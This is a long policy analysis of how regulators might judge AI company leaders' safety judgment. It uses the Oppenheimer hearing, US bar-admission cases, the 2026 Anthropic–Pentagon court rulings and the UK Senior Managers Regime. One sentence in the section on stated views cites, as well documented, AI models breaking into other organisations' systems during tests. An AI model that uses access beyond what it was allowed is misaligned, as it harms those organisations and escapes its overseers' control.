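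A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone. A company might have good reasons to stay silent about security, for example. Wang and colleagues blame part of this uncertainty on the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor them. The study also doesn't compare these companies with developers that promised nothing, so it can't show whether the promises made any difference.

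All 16 companies had accepted the same commitments, yet one scored 83% and another 13%, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, each scored at least 60%, so membership was a better guide to a company's score than the promise was. Even OpenAI's top score is limited reassurance, since the company reportedly never gave its safety team the computing power it had publicly promised.

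### Leaders who warned of extinction and kept building

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it. Their companies have since trained far more capable models. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. He had incorporated his own AI developer, xAI, that month.

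Alarm about AI may even lead people to build it. Altman wrote in a February 2015 post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Nobody was vetting him, so he had little reason to say what a regulator would want to hear, but a reader of his post could still have guessed wrong about what he would do next.

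Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. Altman has argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives society time to adapt. Both arguments are consistent with believing that AI is dangerous. Amodei can say, as he did in September 2025, that there is about a 25% chance of things going very badly, and sincerely believe that his company lowers that chance.

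A leader can use the argument for staying at the frontier to excuse almost any decision. They can defend each new model as necessary to keep up, and so can every competitor. A reviewer who fully accepted the argument would still not know which model the leader would hold back, or what evidence that decision would require.

Stated views can also change with the audience. In May 2023 Altman urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have learned something in between, and revising a view is part of safety judgment. The politics of AI had also changed. A reviewer couldn't tell from the two statements which of these explains the difference, and would have to find out what Altman had read and whom he had consulted between the hearings.

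### The Oppenheimer hearing

American officials have previously punished an expert at least partly for his view of a catastrophic technology. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme. In October 1949 the committee advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

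The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. Its letter of charges dealt mostly with his past friendships with Communists, but it ended with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. All three members concluded that he was loyal and had kept secrets well. Two of them voted against him anyway, for four reasons:

1. His conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for security rules.
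2. He was too open to influence from other people.
3. His conduct over the hydrogen bomb was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about his future work for the government.
4. He had been less than candid with the board.

On the third point, the majority said it didn't question Oppenheimer's right to his opinion, which other competent and devoted people had shared. But it thought the project would have gone ahead with more vigour if he had supported it enthusiastically, before or after Truman's decision. Oppenheimer's job was to advise on this question, and two members of the board held the effect of his advice against him. They also expected him to go well beyond obedience and be enthusiastic about the policy even after he had lost the argument. Ward Evans, a chemist and the third member, wrote in his dissent that nothing in the testimony showed that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's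 development.

The AEC's five commissioners made the final decision on 29 June, voting 4 to 1, and relied on other reasons. The majority opinion cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and associations with Communists that went beyond what was prudent. Much of the evidence about his character concerned his conduct. In 1943 a friend had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but later told security officers a false story about the incident. The commissioners said that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that they gave it no importance.

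The AEC's stated reasons are much better than the board's, because lying to security officers bears directly on whether someone should hold a clearance, while advice against building a weapon does not. But the AEC had already cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, with the 1943 episode in his file. Lewis Strauss, its chairman in 1954, had argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 against the advice of Oppenheimer's committee. The commissioners probably would not have reopened such an old matter if Oppenheimer had supported the bomb. A regulator that dislikes someone's opinion can usually find another reason to object if the person's file is long enough.

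The hearing was also unfair in other ways. For instance, the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it heard to the AEC. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the AEC's decision because the agency had broken its own rules. The historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out that her order rested on procedure. She did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

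Wellerstein's distinction matters for anyone designing a review of AI leaders. Fair procedure would have given Oppenheimer's lawyers the documents they needed and stopped the FBI from listening to their calls, but two board members could still have counted his lack of enthusiasm against him. The case is only an analogy, because a security clearance gives access to secrets, not permission to run a company. But reviewers of AI leaders would face much the same temptation. The officials in Oppenheimer's case had to judge an expert who disagreed with them about a technology that could kill millions of people, and some of them treated his disagreement as a personal defect.

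### What bar examiners may ask about beliefs

US constitutional law limits this kind of inquiry, and some of the most useful rulings concern lawyers. American states check whether applicants have good moral character before licensing them to practice law. During the Cold War, many examiners asked applicants about Communism.

New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, used false names and been arrested several times. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for him. The justices said a state may set high standards, but each must be rationally connected to a person's fitness to practise law. Party membership that had ended about fifteen years earlier did not show that he had a bad character now. This requirement is close to the nexus test that nuclear regulators later used.

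The Court decided *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* on the same day. Raphael Konigsberg had refused to answer questions about his politics and had written newspaper columns that harshly criticised public officials. The Court held that neither fact was good evidence of bad character. California then held another hearing, asked again whether he was a Communist, and rejected him for obstructing its inquiry by refusing to answer. In 1961 the Court upheld that decision by 5 votes to 4, which meant that examiners could reject Konigsberg for his silence even though they could not infer bad character from it.

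Ten years later the justices tried to separate questions about belief from questions about intended action, in two cases decided on the same day by the same narrow margin. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), Sara Baird had listed the organisations she belonged to but refused to say whether she had ever been a member of the Communist Party or any group that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The Court said Arizona could not reject her for refusing to answer. According to the main opinion, which four justices supported, a state may not ask about a person's views or associations solely to withhold a benefit because of what the person believes.

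In *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond* (1971), the Court allowed New York's narrower questions. The state asked whether an applicant had joined a group knowing that it advocated violent overthrow of the government and, if so, whether the applicant had specifically intended to further that aim. It also asked whether the applicant could sincerely swear to support the Constitution. Justice Potter Stewart was in the majority in both cases, which suggests how much the exact wording mattered.

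If courts applied these rulings to AI, a regulator that asked candidates whether they believed AI could cause extinction and rejected those who said no would be doing much the same thing as Arizona did to Baird. Asking whether a candidate had ever released a model knowing it had failed a required test would be much safer legally, because the question concerns what the person knew and did.

The analogy has weak points. The Court was protecting political beliefs from examiners who had only a remote interest in them, while an opinion about AI risk obviously bears on running an AI developer. A court might treat such an opinion as part of professional competence. The justices were also closely divided, and nobody has tested these cases against a licensing scheme for technology executives. The rulings restrain only the government, so a company's directors can ask a prospective chief executive anything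 about AI risk that employment law allows.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts had to decide whether the US government had punished Anthropic, an AI developer, for its views on safety. The government acted against the company and not its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but his public statements were at the centre of the dispute.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company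 worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded terms that would allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the company thought surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth made it formal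 on 3 March under two statutes, so two courts heard the challenge.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech. The department had written in its own memorandum that the risk had escalated partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had existed for two years, and the department had never called them a security risk. Its lawyers argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had turned down the terms without speaking publicly, but Lin held that they had not proved this. She also found that the government had exceeded its authority under the statute and given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand.

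Four weeks later, on 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2 to 1 for the government under the other statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's passage on free speech. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy caused the exclusion. He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and that the department had given it a large contract anyway. Negotiations had also continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. By the judge's account, the department acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

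Both judges relied heavily on the sequence of events, which can't really settle the question. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the contract and publicly criticized the government, so anything that came after the refusal also came after the criticism. The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

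In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had anticipated the difficulty. It argued that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something, even on principle, isn't automatically punishing speech. But it also described the president's phrase "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as close to an admission that the company's opinions had annoyed them. Katsas gave such language little weight.

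Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute and did not address free speech. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. The majority held that a supplier's motives are irrelevant. Under that reading, a company can count as a security risk for openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

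Both rulings stood in late autumn. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, even though Lin struck down the parallel designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the affair has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. In August Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's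 Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision.

The courts disagreed about why the government acted, but not about whether the Constitution protects arguments over AI safety. A suitability regulator that rejected a chief executive soon after he criticised it would face the same dispute about its motives. It could start with Lin's question of whether it would still have rejected him if he had done the same things but said nothing. If the answer is no, the regulator is judging his speech.

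Regulators could use a test of leaders' opinions about AI risk against cautious leaders as well as the reckless optimists its supporters probably have in mind. Oppenheimer and Anthropic were both more cautious than the officials they dealt with. After an election, an office with the power to reject people who dismiss extinction could start rejecting people who take it seriously, perhaps calling them alarmists whose delays were helping China. Supporters of the original test would find it hard to object in principle, because they had already agreed that officials may choose the correct opinion.

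### When a view predicts a refusal

A reviewer can still consider statements that are close to a forecast of how the candidate will do the job. Suppose the law lets a regulator order a developer to halt a training run, and a candidate for chief executive announces that he would never obey such an order. The regulator could reasonably reject him for his stated intention to break a rule, without having to judge whether the rule was wise. New York's question about the oath, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Wadmond*, worked in a similar way.

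The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic's case was of this kind. The department wanted a supplier that would allow every lawful use, and Anthropic had said it would not. Lin accepted that the department was free to buy from another supplier. Whether a refusal like this also justifies calling a company a security risk is a much harder question.

It is reasonable to ask whether an applicant would refuse a duty, but a regulator that may invent remote duties can use this test to exclude nearly anyone. In *In re Summers* (1945), the Supreme Court let Illinois refuse to admit Clyde Summers, a pacifist, to the bar. The state constitution made men liable for militia service in wartime, and Summers would not fight. He would, in a sense, predictably have refused a duty, but that duty had almost nothing to do with practising law. Justice Hugo Black noted in dissent that Illinois had not drafted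 anyone into its militia since 1864.

The argument should apply only when the duty already exists in law, it belongs to the post, and the candidate's statement implies a refusal to perform it. Oppenheimer's case does not meet the last condition, because he had not refused to do anything after Truman's decision. The board's majority predicted only that he would be unenthusiastic.

A candidate's estimate of the risk of catastrophe also doesn't reliably predict whether he would obey a halt order. A candidate who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% may obey every halt order because it is the law. Another who puts it at 30% may disobey one, having convinced himself that a less careful competitor would use the delay to take the lead. To find out which would comply, a reviewer has to ask about halt orders, and preferably look at how each has responded to unwelcome instructions before.

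A candidate's stated views can show incompetence when they contradict strong evidence. An airline should not appoint a chief pilot who thinks ice on the wings is harmless, however sincerely he believes it, because the evidence that it is dangerous is overwhelming. Similarly, a regulator could mark down a candidate who denied something well documented, such as that AI models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from zero to well over 50%, so a regulator can't mark a candidate's estimate as right or wrong, and one that sounds wrong is weaker evidence of incompetence.

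### Asking about decisions

A reviewer can often ask about a decision rather than an opinion, for example "What evidence made you delay a release?" instead of "How likely is catastrophe?"

Imagine two candidates who answer both questions. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and speaks about it movingly, but can't remember ever delaying a release. The other says she has never been able to settle on a figure. She then describes how, in March, she postponed a launch by five weeks after a test showed the model gave more help with growing a dangerous virus than the company had expected. The head of sales objected. The candidate ordered a second test from an outside laboratory and released the model once new filters had cut the help to a level she had fixed in advance.

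The first question favours the first candidate, at least if the regulator is worried about AI. The second produces an account the reviewer can check, because there should be a dated test report, a message postponing the launch, an invoice from the laboratory and a head of sales who remembers the delay. If the filters came first and the level was set afterwards, the reviewer will have learned something about the second candidate's honesty as well as her judgment. The first candidate may still have a good explanation, since perhaps none of his models was capable enough to need a delay.

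The question about delays is also biased, because a reviewer who asks it presumes that a good leader will have delayed something. Candidates would soon learn to prepare a story about a delay that took courage. A reviewer should therefore also ask, "Which warning did you decide not to act on, and why?" Someone who can describe the evidence for and against a release that went ahead may have better judgment than someone who delays whenever anybody objects.

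Other questions about opinions can be turned into questions about decisions in the same way:

| Question about views | Question about conduct | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Would you stop if a model looked dangerous? | Which test result would stop your next release, and who can order the stop? | Whether a document from before the test names the result and the person |
| Is safety your top priority? | What did your safety team last ask for that you refused? | The request, the refusal and what the money or computing power went to instead |
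| Do you welcome disagreement? | Who last persuaded you that you were wrong about a risk? | That person's account, and whether he or she still has the same job |
| Do you support outside testing? | Which finding by an outside tester did you dispute, and what happened next? | The tester's report and the company's reply |

Someone who has never run an AI developer can answer most of these questions with examples from another job. A former hospital director or airline executive will have refused requests and overruled warnings. The reviewer would then have to judge how far that experience carries over, which is difficult for any outside appointment.

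A reviewer can still fairly ask what chance of serious harm a leader assumed when approving a particular release, where that estimate came from and what would have changed it. Leader D in the earlier release example would have no answer, and the reviewer could see that without an official figure.

Stated views are also useful when a leader has given different ones to different audiences. Suppose an executive warns a legislature that the company's next model could help terrorists make a weapon, and in the same week assures investors that the model carries no serious risks. A reviewer can tell that at least one audience has been misled without knowing how dangerous the model is. Misleading an audience is a matter of integrity, which suitability reviews already cover.

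## Ways to design a review, and the case for judging the organisation

A regulator that judged AI leaders by their conduct would still have to decide when to do so and what should follow. It could act before an appointment or after a warning sign, and examine one person or the whole board. It could also write down what each leader is responsible for and punish those who neglect it, without assessing anyone's judgment.

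| Design | Evidence the regulator needs | Scope for abuse | Effect on a founder who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment as a condition of approval | Decisions from earlier jobs, references and interviews | Large, because officials can refuse someone on an impression | Little, if the founder already has the job or can install an ally |
| Reassessment after defined events | Dated records of the event and of what the leader did about it | Moderate, depending on who lists the events and how vaguely | Reaches a sitting founder, but losing the job does not remove the votes |
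| Collective test of the board | Directors' knowledge, minutes and signs of real challenge | Smaller, though officials could press for friendly directors | Little, if the founder can replace the directors |
| Named duties with liability afterwards | A broken rule, a record of who was responsible, and proof of what that person failed to do | Smallest beforehand, but officials can choose whom to pursue | Reaches a founder who holds a named duty, though a billionaire may shrug off a fine |

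### Approval, triggers and boards

Only the first design could stop a reckless person from taking the job. But the people who run the leading AI developers already have their jobs. When the UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, it let most already-approved bankers move to the equivalent new role without a fresh assessment. An AI law with the same transition would exempt the executives its supporters most want to examine. Without such a transition, a new regulator would have to assess them all at once, before it had any experience.

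The review would also be slow. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gives a median of 28 days for deciding applications, down from 62 a year earlier. Four weeks is enough to check references, but probably not to reconstruct how a candidate made five release decisions.

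A regulator unsure of a candidate could approve her for two years, or on condition that someone else makes release decisions. UK regulators can already do this but seldom do. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that they can impose a condition or time limit only by issuing formal notices, which carry a stigma. The government plans to let firms ask for such terms without the notices. An AI regulator would want this option from the start, since its evidence about judgment will rarely justify a flat refusal.

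Reassessment after defined events can draw on what the leader has done in the job. One respondent to the PRA wanted firms to reassess people at trigger points instead of every year. The PRA replied that the law currently requires the annual check and that it would consider bigger changes later.

For an AI developer, the triggers might be overriding a release condition, filing a serious incident report late, dismissing the head of safety, or loosening a threshold shortly after a model came close to it. A trigger should only start an inquiry. A leader may have had an excellent reason to dismiss the head of safety, for example, and the regulator would need to find out whether that was so.

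Triggers based on a developer's own promises would favour companies that promise little, unless the regulator set minimum conditions for everyone. Vague triggers would be worse, because one such as "conduct that raises concern about safety culture" would let an official reopen the review of any executive who had annoyed a minister.

A collective test of the board requires less of any one person and ends fewer careers. The EU's bank guidelines already include a version, which checks whether the board's decisions show that it understands particular risks. But a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who disagree. At such a company, the test would measure the board on the day of the assessment and be a poor guide to what would happen in a dispute.

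UK regulators can address part of the founder problem. Since April 2026 the PRA has treated a controlling shareholder as a senior manager if they have significant influence over a firm's day-to-day management, whatever their title. It expected the extra burden to be small, because controllers already need approval based on their reputation, knowledge, skills and experience. In some cases UK regulators can also suspend the votes attached to an unsuitable controller's shares and ask a court to order a sale. Without such a power, a founder removed as chief executive could use their votes to elect a loyal successor.

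### Named duties and the Senior Managers Regime

The fourth design does not require anyone to assess judgment in advance. The UK adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it very hard to punish the people in charge of failed banks. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* quotes the parliamentary commission that proposed the change as blaming an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility". Because the whole board had taken part in a bad decision, regulators struggled to hold any one member responsible for it.

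The regime breaks this up as follows:

1. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that lists what he or she is in charge of. A map for the whole firm shows how the statements fit together, so that no important area lacks an owner.
2. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator uses these documents to identify the manager responsible for that area.
3. The regulator must then prove that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.
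4. If it succeeds, it can fine the manager or restrict what he or she may do. It can also ban someone it finds unfit.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof in the third step on the manager. A 2013 law would have required senior bankers to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The industry protested that this made bankers guilty until proved innocent, and Parliament reversed the burden in 2016, before the provision took effect.

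When the PRA decides what counts as reasonable, it considers circumstances such as how long the manager had been in the role and how much time there was to act. An AI executive who inherited a broken monitoring system last week would be in a better position than one who had run it for two years.

The "reasonable steps" test comes close to assessing a manager's safety judgment after the fact. The regulator asks what the manager noticed, how they responded, and whether a sensible person would have done more. It doesn't need to decide whether the manager is a good judge of risk in general.

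The best example is the PRA's 2023 fine of £81,620 on Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. A supplier had told the bank that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check. He was honest and experienced, so an ordinary suitability review would have given little reason to reject him. An AI executive who accepted a contractor's assurance that a test environment had no connection to the internet would make much the same mistake.

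Cases like this are rare. In an early reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA reported 34 investigations involving senior managers, which had led to one fine and a decision to impose another. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* later reported 64 investigations and one completed enforcement action. By 2024, two senior managers had received final notices and 33 investigations were still active, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*.

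The best-known target is Jes Staley, who ran Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 because he had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising someone he had hired. They found that he had not acted with due skill, care and diligence, but did not accuse him of lacking integrity, and he kept his job. In 2023 the FCA fined him another £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

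The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026), reports that regulators now say the regime has succeeded more as a deterrent than as a source of penalties, and that the industry is still waiting for a case that clarifies the duty of responsibility, the formal name for the third step above. The PRA fined Abarca under a related conduct rule instead. More cases may be coming, since the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, six of which concerned only individuals.

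The deterrence claim is hard to check, because a regime could produce few cases either by frightening managers into behaving well or by going unenforced. The idea that personal liability gets attention has some support. One speaker quoted by the compliance news service GRIP said that a board "nods off" when it hears about companies being fined and wakes up when the directors themselves might be.

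Deterrence is especially weak against bad judgment, because a leader who honestly thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible will also think being punished for one is nearly impossible. Since 2016, it has been a crime in the UK for a senior banker to make a reckless decision that causes their bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have faced trial for it. A similar offence for AI would frighten cautious executives more than complacent ones.

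Duties attached to small, frequent steps would work better. A leader who doubts that a model could help anyone build a weapon would still expect the regulator to notice a missing test report. An AI law could make a named executive responsible for having the test done, reading the result and recording a decision, and punish a failure at any of these steps without waiting for someone to be hurt.

### What the UK is changing

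The UK is loosening the regime, especially the part that relies on approval. The government and both regulators want to halve its administrative burden. They opened consultations in July 2025 and made the first changes in April 2026, mostly to deadlines, forms and criminal record checks.

The next changes need legislation. HM Treasury plans to let regulators choose some senior posts for which a firm may assess its own candidate and need only notify the regulator. It also plans to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute and let regulators set them in their own rules. UK Parliament's page for the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November.

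On 22 October the regulators published proposals for using these powers. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), they would abolish formal certification for staff below the top level and replace approval with notification for some senior roles. People appointed by notification would still have the duty of responsibility. The FCA expects large savings but concedes that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Responses are due by 22 January 2027.

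Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* also think notification could let unsuitable people into senior roles. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation had worried that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its parent company. The same concern would arise at an AI developer if the founder pushed for a preferred candidate.

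The country with perhaps the most developed system of this kind has therefore decided that checking so many people in advance is not worthwhile, though it still holds them liable afterwards. That counts somewhat against the first design. But after a bank fails, regulators can still compensate depositors and pursue the managers. Even a well-drafted statement of responsibilities would do little to make up for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

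### Making the organisation harder to misuse

All four designs concern the people in charge. A regulator could instead accept that some leaders will judge badly and make it hard for them to act on their bad judgments.

One way to do this is to require safety cases, like those OpenAI now prepares for its models. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Operators cannot start until the regulator accepts it. The requirement applies to all managers, however good or bad their judgment is, and makes them write down assumptions that an outsider can challenge.

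A developer can also give somebody the job of objecting. The best evidence for this comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of large US bank holding companies by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. Their index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was included whether the chief risk officer was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

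Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

Relative pay is a good measure of a risk officer's influence, because a bank can easily make an executive look important on an organisation chart but seldom pays well for someone it ignores. Financial experts on American bank boards seem to have helped their banks take risks, whereas a well-paid risk officer has a reason to resist risk-taking.

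The study can't prove that strong risk managers caused the better results, since cautious owners might both hire powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing banks with themselves over time, but a bank's attitude to risk can change along with its staff. Bank risk officers could also learn from plenty of ordinary losses, whereas an AI safety chief has much less evidence to learn from.

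Outside inspection is the third possibility. Embedded assessors have begun to provide a voluntary version of it, though their contracts limit what they can see and publish.

Whether such controls beat vetting depends mostly on whether leaders with poor judgment can weaken them. Suppose 100 companies each face one release decision. Twenty have such leaders, who would all release a dangerous model, and the other 80 leaders would each do so 5% of the time. Vetting uses the imaginary test described earlier, which catches 70% of candidates with poor judgment, and every replacement must also pass it. The alternative is an internal check that stops half of all dangerous releases.

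| Policy | Dangerous releases |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24 |
| Vetting alone | 13 |
| Internal check alone, equally effective everywhere | 12 |
| Internal check alone, but it stops only a fifth of poor leaders' dangerous releases | 18 |
| Vetting plus the weakened check | 9 |

If the check works on everybody, it does slightly better than a very good test, without ending any sound candidate's career. If poor leaders can mostly disable the check, vetting with the very good test does better. But a test as accurate as an average structured interview would leave about 18 dangerous releases, no better than the weakened check. Real reviewers are unlikely to do even that well, so the organisational approach looks stronger unless leaders can undermine the controls almost completely.

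### How a dominant leader gets round the controls

A company's leaders can sometimes remove or sideline the people who run its risk function while keeping the function on paper, as happened at two banks. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he had warned its directors that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS dismissed him in 2004 and replaced him with a sales manager. The bank denied that his warnings were the reason, and an accounting firm that investigated sided with the bank. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. At Lehman Brothers, senior executives sidelined the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and in 2007 moved her to a job in government relations.

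A safety case can be equally hollow. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

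Rules can make the controls harder to remove. EU banking law, for example, forbids a bank from dismissing its head of risk management unless the directors who oversee its executives approve first. This protects the head of risk management from the chief executive, but not from a founder who chooses those directors. An AI law could go further and require the regulator to approve a safety chief's dismissal, or at least to interview the departing chief.

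This reply therefore supports a limited kind of personal review. A regulator that relies on a company's controls has good reason to ask whether the leader respects them. That question is much narrower than whether the leader has good judgment, and the regulator can often answer it from dated records.

### Choosing people privately

Two AI developers already have bodies that are supposed to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit, and these bodies choose or supervise leaders without a regulator's involvement.

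Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust's early choices were Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its chair explained the choice of Hastings by citing his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society.

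Those are sensible reasons, but they don't show how Hastings weighs a small chance of disaster. Anthropic has said it wants trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It has not published comparable criteria for the directors those trustees elect, or explained how the trustees would recognise good safety judgment. Both appointees had built large technology companies. That experience is useful on a board that must supervise one, and it is also the kind that ordinary suitability reviews already reward.

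The trust could in principle act as a suitability regulator would, since a board majority can replace a chief executive. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic disclosed this provision in its announcement but did not specify how large the majority must be.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more specific job, which is to oversee the company's safety decisions. Altman was one of its first members in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments:

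- The committee belongs to the foundation's board and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
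- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These commitments give state officials some leverage over a private committee, leverage that Anthropic's trust does not obviously give them. They cover the committee's position and powers in much more detail than the qualifications its members should have, and the public has no standard for judging whether those members are good at the job.

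OpenAI's history also shows that formal power can be worth little against a popular leader. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the dispute had not been about product safety and that his conduct had not required his removal. Even so, any director who considers blocking a release will remember those directors' departure.

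Private selection has an advantage over a public review. Trustees can reject a candidate because they dislike his attitude to risk without infringing anyone's right to free speech, and they can do it quietly, before his reputation suffers. But outsiders can't tell whether trustees ever reject anyone for this reason.

### Who would decide

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasised that the body could screen advanced models and coordinate a slowdown. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts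 and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States.

The body would test models, not leaders. Hassabis mentions people only when he lists "vetting key personnel" among the good practices that developers should "be encouraged" to adopt. It comes straight after cybersecurity in the list, so he may mean checking staff for spies. Either way, the company would do the vetting, and people who report to a chief executive are unlikely to vet him strictly.

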